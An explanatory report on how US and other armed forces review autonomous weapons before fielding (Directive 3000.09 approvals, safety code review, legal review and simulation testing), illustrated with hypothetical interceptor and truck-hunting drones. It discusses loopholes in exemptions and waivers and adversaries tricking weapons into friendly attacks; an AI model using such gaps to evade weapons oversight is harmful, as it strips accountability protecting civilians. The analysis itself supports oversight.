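# Reviewing autonomous military systems before fielding: code safety, concept and legal review, and performance testing in simulation

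## What is reviewed, at what stage and by whom

An autonomous military system is a machine that carries out a task for an armed force without an operator steering it from moment to moment. Some haul supplies or survey the seabed, and others are weapons. Before an armed force puts one into service, senior officials review the idea behind it, lawyers assess whether anyone could use it lawfully, safety engineers examine how its hardware and software could accidentally hurt someone, and testers check what it does. Much of the testing happens in simulation because live trials are expensive and cover few situations.

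The United States has published its rules for this work more fully than other military powers. The central one is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This includes weapons that an operator watches and can call off, which the directive calls operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems. If the operator picks the targets and the machine only handles the tracking, timing or final homing, the weapon is semi-autonomous. People disagree about these terms, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions rather than replacing them.

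### The parts of the machine

A hypothetical example is a small uncrewed aircraft that guards an airfield by intercepting attack drones. Its parts and all the figures for it are also invented.

It relies on a radar on the ground, which reports where things are flying, and a camera in its nose. An image-recognition network labels the object in the camera's picture as an attack drone, another aircraft or a bird. The network is a learned component, meaning that engineers fitted its numbers to a large collection of labelled pictures instead of writing rules for telling a drone from a bird.

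The policy is the rule that turns this information into an action. Ten times a second, it chooses to intercept, follow, hold or break off. In this aircraft, the policy is also a learned component. A training program ran many simulated engagements and adjusted the policy's numbers to favour choices that stopped drones. Conventional flight code, which programmers wrote line by line, keeps the aircraft stable and turns "intercept" into movements of the control surfaces and throttle. The aircraft intercepts a drone by colliding with it, which destroys both. An operator on the base has a screen showing the camera's picture, the label and the policy's chosen action, and a button that calls the aircraft off.

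The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a handbook for people who test such systems, describes a driverless ground vehicle that uses machine learning for vision and may use complex hand-written rules for route planning. A third component combines the two to decide when to brake, steer and signal. The guidebook also notes that a system can be autonomous without any machine learning.

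It also compares an AI component to an aircraft's flight controls, which engineers test alone and then again as part of the whole aircraft. Tested alone, the image-recognition network might label 99 pictures in 100 correctly. A test of the whole system measures how often drones get through to the airfield, which may be quite often if the remaining errors fall mostly on drones that approach out of the sun.

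### Reading the code and judging the behaviour

In simplified form, the code that runs the interception policy could look like this:

```python
ACTIONS = ["intercept", "follow", "hold", "break off"]

def choose_action(x):           # x: 24 numbers describing the scene
    h = relu(W1 @ x + b1)       # gives 128 numbers
    h = relu(W2 @ h + b2)       # gives 128 numbers
    scores = W3 @ h + b3        # gives one score per action
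    return ACTIONS[argmax(scores)]
```

The 24 numbers in `x` include the distance to the object, its speed and the camera network's label. Each line multiplies its input by a table of trained numbers (`W1`, `W2` or `W3`) and adds another set of trained numbers (`b1`, `b2` or `b3`). The function `relu` replaces negative results with zero. The program then selects the action with the highest score.

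A reviewer can find a serious fault in this code within a minute. Suppose a broken sensor sends "not a number", the marker computers use for an undefined result, instead of the distance. Multiplication spreads the marker to all four scores. In NumPy, the usual numerical library for Python, `argmax` then returns the first position in the list, which is "intercept", so the aircraft attacks. Checking the input and choosing a safer default would fix this. The reviewer would also ask whether the distance arrives in metres or feet, and whether the file of trained numbers on the aircraft is the one the testers examined.

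A reviewer cannot learn from reading the code what the aircraft does when a rescue helicopter crosses the runway. That depends on the trained numbers. Even this toy network has 20,228 of them, and no single one stands for "helicopter". Loading the numbers from a different training run leaves the code unchanged, but the aircraft may then ram a helicopter that it used to leave alone. Wood and Hamilton (2026) point out in *Winning by the Rules* that in models with millions or billions of such numbers, small changes to the data or the training process can shift behaviour considerably, often in ways that are hard to follow.

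So somebody has to run the policy in the situation, or in a simulation of it, and observe what it does. A hand-written policy would be easier to judge by reading it. If the rule were "intercept only objects with the label *attack drone*", a reader could tell that the system wouldn't intercept a correctly labelled helicopter. Reviewers would still have to test whether the system labels helicopters correctly.

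### Who answers for the behaviour

The main claim of the Department of Defense's guidebook is that when a system takes physical actions without human control, responsibility for safety, and the risk that goes with it, shifts from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester. This is because the pilot of a remotely controlled aircraft who sees a helicopter can turn away even if the software is bad, but without a pilot, no one can correct the software's choice.

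The guidebook took years to prepare. The Pentagon office for developmental testing held workshops on autonomous systems in 2015, 2019 and 2022, according to *Autonomous Systems*, a web page of the Department of War (the administration's current name for the Department of Defense). A statistics centre working for the office gathered lessons from the military, NASA, industry and universities. The office planned to publish the guidebook in 2024, but it appeared in September 2025.

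The guidance covers military systems that act physically on land, in water, in the air or in space, with or without weapons, from early simulation to checks after they enter service. It excludes business software, decision aids that do not physically act, and simple automatic machines. It is advice and explicitly not a directive. The difficulties it lists include requirements too vague to test, unrealistic data, and "black box" components whose performance is unknown in untested scenarios. It recommends gathering evidence in many rounds, from simulation and live trials, and combining it in an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

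The claim about responsibility is best read as describing where the safety work has to be done. It does not excuse the user, since Directive 3000.09 still requires those who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to use appropriate care and obey the law of war. The airfield aircraft also has an operator, so by the guidebook's own wording responsibility shifts only partly.

How well an operator can check the system's decision depends on the time available. If the camera can first tell a drone from a bird at 500 metres, and the two machines approach each other at 100 metres a second, the operator has five seconds to disagree. That time helps only if designers made the screen quick to read and testers tried it on tired people at night.

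### From concept to fielding

A new system starts as a concept. For example, a military service might decide that it wants airfields defended against drones and sketch how an aircraft could do it. Laboratory work, early prototypes and field experiments follow. Systems at this stage, which the Pentagon calls science and technology, do not need to go through the senior review, Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told Breaking Defense (2023). A team could therefore build the aircraft and fly it at a test range before any senior official had approved it as a weapon.

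The next stage is formal development, when approvals begin. For the largest programmes, it starts at a decision point called Milestone B. For others, under the Department of Defense's directive, it starts after the preliminary design review that ends the phase in which engineers mature the technology. The last stage is fielding, which means making the weapon available for operational use rather than for tests, exercises or experiments. This definition applies however the department bought the weapon. If a commander assigned a prototype of the airfield aircraft to guard a working base, that would be fielding.

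The reviews fall along this path as follows.

| Review | When | Who does it | What they work from | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior review | Before formal development and again before fielding | Three top officials, with a working group to support them | The design, the plan for its use and the test plans; later, the test results | Development or fielding |
| Legal review | A preliminary one before development, a further one before fielding | The service's lawyers, in coordination with the department's General Counsel | A description of the weapon and its expected use, with evidence of what it does | Senior approval, which requires a completed legal review |
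| System safety review | Throughout design and testing | The service's safety engineers, under Military Standard 882E | Designs, code and lists of hazards | Exposure of people to a risk that no authorised official has accepted |
| Developmental test | From the writing of requirements onwards | Contractors and government test teams | Requirements, simulators, components and prototypes | Nothing directly; the results go to those who decide |
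| Operational test | Late in development, before full use | Typical users and independent testers | The complete system, trained operators and realistic opponents | Fielding, in so far as the results persuade those who decide |

For most weapons, developmental testing has in practice come after the design was settled. The Pentagon's general instruction on testing calls for testers to be involved while the requirements are still being written, so that each requirement is measurable and achievable, but according to the Department of Defense's guidebook, such early involvement "has often been minimal". Early involvement matters more for autonomous systems because designers have to build in the means of testing them. If the airfield aircraft does not record its policy's inputs and the scores the policy produced, testers who see it chase a gull will not know whether the camera network or the policy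 caused the error.

The guidebook would also have the stages overlap, with contractor, developmental and operational tests feeding one another in place of a strict sequence.

Three officials conduct the senior review, once before development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer, take part both times. The third official in the first review is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who also oversees developmental testing. The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, who manages purchasing and maintenance, takes that seat in the second review, so the official in charge of developmental testing has no vote once the test results are available.

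The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has none at either point, though this official approves the operational test plans of major programmes and judges whether the testing met the standard. Both offices do have representatives in the working group.

If the senior officials refuse, the instruction in the Department of Defense's directive is "Do not develop or field the system." The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive their review in cases of urgent military need, and some operator-supervised defensive weapons are exempt from it. The airfield aircraft may well be exempt, but it would still have to pass through legal review, safety review and both kinds of testing.

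### Shared evidence and pressure for speed

Wood and Hamilton observe that legal review, senior review and testing, though listed separately in the table, all draw on the same evidence. A lawyer and an Under Secretary both need the testers' figures to judge whether the airfield aircraft can distinguish a drone from an air ambulance. Sharing evidence saves work, but it can also spread an error from one review to the others. If the simulator makes air ambulances too easy to recognise, all three groups of reviewers will make the same mistake, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation.

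Wood and Hamilton's main complaint is that review starts too late. A service will want to retrain a fielded model on fresh data from the theatre, and testing the new version can take longer than building the one after it. If review begins only when the system is ready to deploy, the officials who buy it fall far behind the technology, and any defect found then forces expensive rework of everything built on top. Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence firms, to give advice when the firm wants it, so that review runs alongside development. Advisers whom a firm may ignore might not find the awkward faults. The complaint about timing is more convincing, because in the airfield aircraft a flaw in the camera network's labels would carry over into any policy that engineers had trained on those labels.

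The Pentagon's leaders have recently pushed hard for faster approvals in this field. In a memorandum of 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told approval authorities to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as operational risks. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that he also made Joint Interagency Task Force 401 the repository of common hazard assessments and approved safety measures for reviews of counter-drone weapons. Shared assessments should spare each service from repeating the analysis of hazards such as falling debris. They will help less with a learned policy, whose hazards depend on how it was trained.

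Under the corrected guidance dated 5 November, officials record any delay or denial of their counter-drone requests as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Completed legal reviews go to the General Counsel through the task force's legal adviser. The reviews remain, but a reviewer who turned down the airfield aircraft for a good reason would now be recorded as a source of risk.

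The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, requires the Secretary of War to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum calls for rigorous testing and for an end to "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but does not specify those barriers. The deadline passed in early September, and no replacement appears to have been published by early December, so the January 2023 text is still the latest public version.

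## Reviewing the concept and deciding which approvals are needed

Before anyone writes or trains the software for the airfield aircraft, the service that wants the aircraft has to set down what it is for and how people will use it. Mistakes are easiest to fix at this point. Changing "attack whatever flies at the runway" to "attack these six types of drone" takes a minute on paper, but may take months once engineers have collected and labelled pictures for the camera network.

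### From a concept to requirements

A concept review covers the intended behaviour, the targets, the limits of time and area, the operator's role and the operating conditions, which are the places, weather, enemy actions and communications in which the aircraft should work. For each of these, reviewers ask whether a tester could later show that the finished aircraft falls short. "Protects the base from drones" gives a tester nothing to measure. With invented figures, as before, the wording could change like this:

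| Part of the concept | First wording | Wording a tester can use |
|---|---|---|
| Intended behaviour | Stop attack drones | In raids of up to four drones, destroy at least 90 in 100 before they come within 300 metres of a building |
| Targets | Attack only hostile drones | Attack anything other than the six listed types in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters |
| Operating conditions | Work in all weathers | Meet both figures by day and night, in winds up to 12 metres a second, with 2 kilometres' visibility and under the listed kinds of jamming |
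| Time and area | Stay near the base | Attack only within 3 kilometres of the radar and break off any chase after 60 seconds |
| Operator's role | Keep a person in charge | Turn away within half a second of the button press; trained operators notice 8 in 10 wrong labels early enough to press it |

The service might have preferred "never" to "1 in 10,000", but no number of trials can demonstrate "never". Even 1 in 10,000 would allow a mistaken attack about every 50 days if the aircraft meets 200 gulls and other harmless objects a day. Reviewers would want a separate and far stricter figure for crewed aircraft, because a base can tolerate occasionally losing one of these aircraft to a gull but not a collision with a helicopter.

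The concept must also specify what happens outside the operating conditions. If fog cuts visibility to 500 metres, for example, the 90-in-100 figure no longer applies, and the concept must specify whether the aircraft stays on the ground or flies and waits for the operator's permission before each attack. If nobody decides this in writing, a programmer will decide it later, or training will determine how the aircraft behaves.

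Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 divides the work of writing such requirements between two offices. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for all the parts that do not use AI. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer sets policy on making AI requirements testable, and the two offices work together on requirements that put the department's ethical principles for AI into practice. The figure of 90 drones in 100 depends on the radar, the camera network, the policy and the flight code together, so it fits neither category, and someone has to be responsible for it across the whole aircraft.

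The directive's best-known rule is hard to treat this way. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the annual National Defense Authorization Act, cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who reads the rule as requiring broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control of it. A commander who checks the evening's flight schedule and then switches the airfield aircraft on for two hours could satisfy the rule without approving any individual attack.

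Reviewers can't directly measure whether the level of human judgement is "appropriate", so they need a substitute they can measure. They could ask trained operators to predict what the aircraft will do in 50 recorded situations, because a commander who can't predict what a weapon will do exercises little judgement by switching it on. Choosing the substitute is a policy decision, and the concept review is the time to make it openly.

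### What Directive 3000.09 covers

Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued the first version of the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for this area, said the January 2023 revision made "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" in a briefing that Breaking Defense reported. He attributed the timing to a rule that directives come up for renewal every ten years.

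The directive covers the whole department and every step from design to use in combat. It applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons alike, whether or not their force is lethal. It leaves out:

- unarmed vehicles, and any autonomous system that is not a weapon
- autonomous tools for cyberspace
- mines and unexploded ordnance
- unguided munitions, and munitions that an operator steers by hand

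So a driverless supply truck needs no approval under it, until someone mounts a gun on the truck and lets software aim it.

The directive also "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," Horowitz told reporters. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the directive binds only the Department of Defense, which leaves out the CIA, and called the revision an inadequate response to the risks of these weapons.

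Targeting software can escape senior review under these rules. For example, a program in a command post might merge radar and camera feeds and recommend a target, which a crew then hits with an ordinary guided missile. As long as the operator keeps the decision, the weapon counts as semi-autonomous, and the senior officials never review how good the recommendations are. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the chain of software that selects targets and times strikes is now a weapon system in its own right, and that the definition should include it. The argument is strongest where operators approve nearly everything the program recommends, because the program is then effectively choosing the targets. But the broader definition would also cover a lot of software that does harmless work, such as plotting friendly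 aircraft on a map, and someone would have to decide which parts of that software count as a weapon.

Weapons that don't need the senior review must still meet the directive's general rules. The services must test them in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. Each weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or get further input from the operator. Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

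### Which weapons need the senior review

The approvals a weapon needs depend first on whether an operator or the weapon itself selects the target. A weapon can still count as semi-autonomous if the operator selects a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of four tanks on a ridge, instead of individual targets. A model of tank is not a specific target group, so a weapon told to attack any tank of that model is selecting its own targets.

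A flow chart in the directive then sorts the cases. In slightly simplified form, it consists of these questions:

1. Does an earlier senior approval already cover this weapon, or does the service intend to use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon?
2. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks materiel (roughly, military equipment) to defend crewed vehicles or staffed installations against attacks that are time-critical or come in overwhelming numbers?
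3. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks materiel to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels?
4. Does it apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, as a jammer does?

One "yes" sends the weapon down the ordinary purchasing route. A weapon with four "no" answers goes to the three senior officials.

The exemption for base defence suits weapons that have to react faster than a person can aim. It is narrow, because the defence must be local and must intercept an attempted attack. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is looser, because the directive's text sets neither condition. A service could try to argue that searching a valley for enemy launchers "defends" the drones it already has flying there, which would stretch the wording but not obviously contradict it.

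The service that wants the weapon makes the first judgement about its category. It should document any exemption before formal development and again before fielding. If it is unsure whether a weapon needs the review, it can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which is made up of representatives of the offices concerned. Asking is optional, so a service can skip this step because it is confident in its own judgement or because it wants to avoid a contrary opinion.

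The word "intend" also matters, because a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt if it has no mode in which the service intends it to work autonomously. A weapon whose software could select targets by itself may therefore be exempt if the manual prohibits that use. A careful reviewer would ask whether the aircraft's software locks that mode or only omits it from the menu.

### The airfield aircraft at home and sent forward

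In its original role, the airfield aircraft meets every condition for base defence. Its operator can monitor the situation and call it off, and its targets are drones with nobody aboard. It flies close to an airfield where people work, and it responds to attacks that are seconds away. The service can record that the conditions are met and proceed without approval from the three senior officials.

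The operator's supervision is the weakest point. The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one *designed* to let operators stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. Giving an operator five seconds and a stop button may meet that definition when one drone approaches. But if twelve approach together and twelve aircraft launch to intercept them, a single operator can't check twelve labels in that time. The service would need more operators, a concept with slower engagements, or a different legal basis.

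Suppose a commander wants to send the same aircraft 40 kilometres forward to find the trucks that launch the drones, rather than wait for raids. Engineers train the camera network on pictures of trucks and add a small warhead. The aircraft will search a valley for half an hour and dive on any launch truck it recognises.

If a surveillance aircraft has found three launch trucks beside a barn and an operator assigns those three as its targets, the weapon is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, even though software does all the flying. If the operator instead orders it to attack any launch truck of a certain model in the valley, the operator has specified only a type of vehicle, and the weapon selects the individual targets.

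None of the exemptions then fits. The aircraft isn't intercepting an attack near a base or protecting uncrewed vehicles. Its force is kinetic, which is enough to rule out the exemption for materiel targets. The truck may also have a crew in its cab, so it's doubtful that the target is only materiel.

The aircraft's clean record at the airfield doesn't remove the need for review either, because the aircraft was exempt there and the senior officials never approved it. The forward version is therefore a modification of a weapon that has never passed the review, and it needs both approvals. The directive separately forbids combatant commanders, who run operations in a region or field of activity, from using or modifying an exempt weapon outside its exemption without the senior officials' approval, so the commander can't simply load new software.

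### What the senior officials check

The officials work from two lists in Section 4 of the directive. Before development they look mainly at the design and plans, and before fielding they look mainly at what the service has built and demonstrated.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows it | The service has demonstrated it with the real controls, training and tactics |
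| Time and area | The design keeps to the commander's limits, or stops or asks | No separate item |
| People and things that are not targets | The design and the plan for its use account for the risk | No separate item |
| Failure and interference | The design reduces both their probability and their consequences | Protections are in place, with monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use |
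| Testing | Plans exist, including for adversary actions | Tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Training and controls | No separate item | Training is adequate; trained operators can readily understand the controls |
| Ethical principles for AI | Plans exist to follow them | Use will be consistent with them |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

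The risk to things that are not targets would probably be the main obstacle to approving the forward version. Suppose 400 ordinary lorries use the valley road during the search, only one launcher is there, and the camera network mistakes 1 lorry in 200 for a launcher. The network would then select about two lorries. If it also identifies the launcher, about two out of three attacks would hit the wrong vehicle, even though the network is right about lorries 99.5 per cent of the time. The officials could approve the same aircraft and software for searching a closed military road but not the valley.

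The communications link is also a problem. At the airfield the operator is a few kilometres away, but in the valley, hills and jamming may cut off the operator's picture. Under the directive, an aircraft that can't keep to its commander's limits has to stop or obtain further instructions, and without a link it can only stop. If the concept is meant mainly for working under jamming, it conflicts with that requirement, and it is much better to discover this before development than after.

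The list for fielding no longer has separate items for limits of time and area, or for risks to people and things that are not targets, even though this is when evidence about them finally becomes available. The directive's general policy still requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon keeps to its limits, so a diligent official would check, but the list does not require anyone to confirm it separately. The directive also sets no fixed standard for passing. Tests must assess performance to a degree that fits the possible consequences, and the directive defines reducing failure as bringing unintended engagements down to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission. It adds that this does not mean seeking the lowest possible risk by never attacking, which is reasonable because a defence that never fires lets every drone through. Without a fixed standard, though,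 two sets of officials could reach different decisions from the same test report without either breaking a rule.

### Modified weapons and urgent cases

An approved weapon must go through both senior reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. In 2023 Lawfare published an analysis welcoming the revised directive for clarifying which weapons need extra scrutiny. The rule for modified weapons is still unclear, because "substantially" is defined only as falling outside what the officials previously approved. Moving the approved truck hunter from desert to forest would probably count. Retraining a camera network on new pictures from the same desert is a harder case, because its code stays the same but its behaviour may change.

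The wording of the first approval therefore matters a good deal. If it covers "launch vehicles in open terrain", a later reviewer can tell whether a wooded valley falls outside it, but almost nothing falls outside an approval for "ground targets".

Any official who takes part in the senior reviews can ask the Deputy Secretary to waive them for urgent military need. The directive does not define urgency or set an end date for the waiver. A waiver removes the senior review and its checklist. The directive still requires the weapon to be tested, made safe and reviewed for legality, but no senior official has to confirm that this has been done.

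Congress has tightened the reporting of waivers but left the waiver itself unchanged. Section 1061 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026 gives the department 30 days to notify the congressional defence committees in writing of each waiver, including the reasons for it, the weapon it covers and how long it is expected to last. The notice must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex. Basumallik and colleagues note that the department needn't report again when a waiver outlasts its expected period, and recommend closing that gap. They have a point, because a six-month waiver could otherwise run for three years without further notice to Congress.

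There appears to be no published count of the review's approvals, refusals or waivers. Breaking Defense observed in 2023 that even the most advanced autonomous weapon programmes were still experiments, which the review does not cover. That may have kept the number low, at least then. Many defensive weapons are also exempt. Section 1066 of the fiscal 2025 act requires annual reports until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, so the defence committees should have figures. Human Rights Watch wanted more openness about the reviews and tighter limits on waivers. Without at least a count, outsiders can't tell whether the review is demanding, a formality or rarely used.

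### The British approach

Britain's Ministry of Defence instead sorts its AI projects by risk. Its Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), applies to AI across the ministry, whether or not the system is armed. Defence organisations appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. Project teams assess the ethical risks throughout the system's life, and riskier cases go to more senior people.

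The airfield aircraft would therefore come under the British rules even in its defensive job, because it contains learned components, and so would a program that schedules lorry repairs. The truck hunter would presumably rank as a much higher risk. This graded system avoids the all-or-nothing American rule, which sends a weapon either to three of the Pentagon's most senior officials or to none of them. But the British approval route depends on how a project team rates its own risk, whereas an outsider who knows how the truck hunter works can apply the American flow chart and get the same answer as the Pentagon.

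### Changes under way

The White House ordered an update to the directive in its June memorandum, NSPM-11. That update is overdue, and the January 2023 version still appears to apply. Congress should learn of a new version quickly, because the fiscal 2024 act requires a briefing within 30 days of any change. It makes sense to replace the ten-year cycle that Horowitz described with yearly reviews when the technology changes this fast, but a service that spends five years developing a weapon may have to meet five versions of the rules.

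The same memorandum gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security systems. White House officials review the methods before any publication, and parts may stay classified. The methods may matter more than the directive's wording, because the officials who sign approvals depend on test results.

Congress has been writing its own rules in the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the House committee's version gave the department a year to update its policy and required procedures to identify which commanders or operators are responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force. The Senate committee went much further, adding a detailed regime for autonomous weapons (*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Arms Control Today). Senator Mark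 Kelly added a provision to keep human authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

The Senate text kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but did not mention the waiver. If it became law, lawyers could argue over whether the Deputy Secretary may still waive a review based on standards that are now statutory. A law would also be harder to change than a directive. Basumallik and colleagues suggest having the law expire after a year or two, which would force Congress to reconsider it.

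The leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. The first two titles of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which cover procurement and research, do not include the Senate's regime. If the negotiators kept it, it is in a later title, perhaps among the general provisions, where Congress put the earlier reporting duties. Those first two titles contain narrower measures relevant to the airfield aircraft, including standards for networked, autonomous weapons used against small drones and changes to an alternative testing route.

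### Speed and its critics

The administration argues for faster approval on the grounds that delay also kills people. In NSPM-11, it blames earlier governments for "undue bureaucracy" while competitors fielded autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. In a strategy memo of 9 January, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well what an AI system does matches what people want from it. A spokesperson for the counter-drone task force told Vincent that it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". The Pentagon is also building a new headquarters, Autonomous Warfare Command, which should begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to a schedule obtained by Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon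 memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

The argument is a good one for an airfield under attack. If enemy drones change every few weeks and approval takes a year, the aircraft will arrive suited to stopping the drones used a year earlier, not the current ones.

Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth a week after NSPM-11 appeared, warning that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American troops, allies and civilians in countries that host US forces (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He argued that a host country might withdraw the use of its bases or airspace after such an accident, which gives an enemy a reason to cause one deliberately by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon has fielded in a hurry. He doubted that 90 days was enough to analyse such risks. He also asked six questions, including whether the department had assessed this threat and whether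 it briefs allies about autonomous weapons on their territory.

Deliberate accidents deserve more attention than they usually get in a concept review. Test planners often picture an enemy who wants the weapon to miss, but Gallego describes one who tricks it into hitting a friendly target. For the airfield aircraft, an enemy could paint or fly something so that an allied helicopter looks like an attack drone. Resisting this would need a different requirement from seeing through decoys. Gallego's letter is weaker in that it objects to a text nobody had seen. NSPM-11 also calls for rigorous testing and for systems that people can monitor and correct, so a directive that speeds up the process need not be less strict.

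The two sides have partly different weapons in mind. The administration's most persuasive examples are defences against drones, most of which are already exempt from the senior review if an operator supervises them. Their delays come from safety review, testing and purchasing, which a shorter Section 4 would not speed up. The exception is a fully autonomous defence, which a service might want against a raid too large for any operator to supervise, and which would need the senior officials' approval. Otherwise, the weapons that would gain most from a quicker senior review are those like the truck hunter, which search for targets among other people's vehicles.

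## Reviewing whether the weapon and its policy are lawful

The airfield aircraft needs a legal review even if it is exempt from the senior review. The lawyers decide whether an armed force could lawfully use the weapon as it expects to, and within what limits. They do not judge whether buying it is wise or approve any particular attack in advance.

### The duty to review new weapons

For most states the duty comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It obliges a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The review covers every rule of international law that binds that state, so two allies can reach different answers about the same weapon. More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but the United States, India, Israel and Turkey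 have not.

The American duty to review weapons comes from the Pentagon's own rules. Wood and Hamilton date its reviews to 1974, three years before the Protocol, and note that Directive 5000.01, on buying weapons, requires them today. Directive 2311.01 sets up the wider programme for obeying the law of war. The Department of Defense cites both in its directive on autonomy when it assigns the General Counsel to coordinate significant legal issues. The Pentagon could rewrite its directives, whereas a party to the Protocol can't rewrite Article 36. The Pentagon's lawyers would still have to apply the same treaties and customary rules.

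Article 36 binds Britain and Australia. British military lawyers do the reviews at the Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre in Shrivenham, and Australia described its process in a paper for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons in 2018. A small group of countries like these are known to review weapons, but the total is unknown because the Protocol does not require states to report. Estimates have usually been around twenty. Ukraine's delegate told the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that some parties to the Protocol have no review procedure and that some states outside it have effective ones.

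A small country that buys the airfield aircraft from abroad may rely on the seller's review. But the seller's lawyers applied the treaties that bind the seller, and they may have assumed a desert airfield with no civilian air traffic nearby.

The US Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* adds legal reviews to the annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons, so Congress, at least, should see more of the American reviews.

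### The reviewer's questions

Reviewers first check whether the law bans this type of weapon outright, as it bans poison, biological weapons and lasers designed to blind. The answer varies by country because the United States and some others have not joined the treaties against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. No treaty bans autonomous weapons as such, so the airfield aircraft passes this check.

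The lawyers next consider unnecessary suffering. The law forbids weapons that by their nature injure people more badly than any military purpose requires. This test mainly concerns the physical effect on the body, so software hardly matters. The airfield aircraft rams uncrewed machines, and the truck hunter carries an ordinary small warhead.

Whether a weapon is inherently indiscriminate depends heavily on its software. A weapon is inherently indiscriminate if nobody can aim it at a particular military target, or if nobody can limit its effects as the law requires. A standard example is the balloon bombs that Japan released across the Pacific in the Second World War, which went wherever the wind took them.

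The reviewers then consider the environment. The Protocol forbids weapons that can be expected to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment. The United States has not accepted that rule, but it is a party to a 1976 treaty that bans altering the environment as a weapon. Leaving some burnt-out batteries around an airfield is far from what either treaty prohibits.

If the weapon has passed the earlier checks, the lawyers ask what limits its users must follow. They distinguish a weapon that is unlawful in itself from a lawful weapon used unlawfully. For example, a rifle is lawful, but shooting a prisoner with it is a crime. Reviewers have to foresee only the weapon's normal or expected use, not every crime someone could commit with it.

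The truck hunter is a harder case than the rifle. About two in three of its attacks in the valley would hit the wrong vehicle, so ordering it to search there would be an indiscriminate attack on almost any reading of the law. But on a closed military road it might hit only launchers, so the weapon is not unlawful in itself, and the lawyers could approve it with limits on where it searches.

### When software selects the target

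Lawyers reviewing a rifle can leave out the choice of target, because a soldier makes that choice later and answers for it. When software selects the target, part of that choice is built into the weapon, so the review has to cover it. The legal duties still fall on people. The *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft from the Geneva group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), puts obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines".

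So a commander who switches the airfield aircraft on for two hours has to ensure, mostly in advance, that every attack in those two hours is lawful. The commander can do this only by relying on what testers have found out about the aircraft, so their performance figures become legal evidence.

The principle of distinction allows attacks only on military targets. To apply it, the lawyers need error rates for each kind of object and each setting the aircraft may encounter.

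Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. If none of the policy's 24 inputs describes what is on the ground, the policy can't make that comparison, so people have to make it beforehand. For example, they could mark a zone over the nearby village in which the aircraft may follow a drone but not ram it. Testers would then have to show that the aircraft doesn't ram drones inside the zone and that debris from collisions elsewhere doesn't fall into it.

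The law also requires attackers to take precautions: they must do what is feasible to check the target, and must call off the attack if the target turns out to be the wrong one. For example, the camera network might change its label from "attack drone" to "another aircraft" 200 metres before impact. Testers can replay such cases and count how often the policy breaks off the attack in time.

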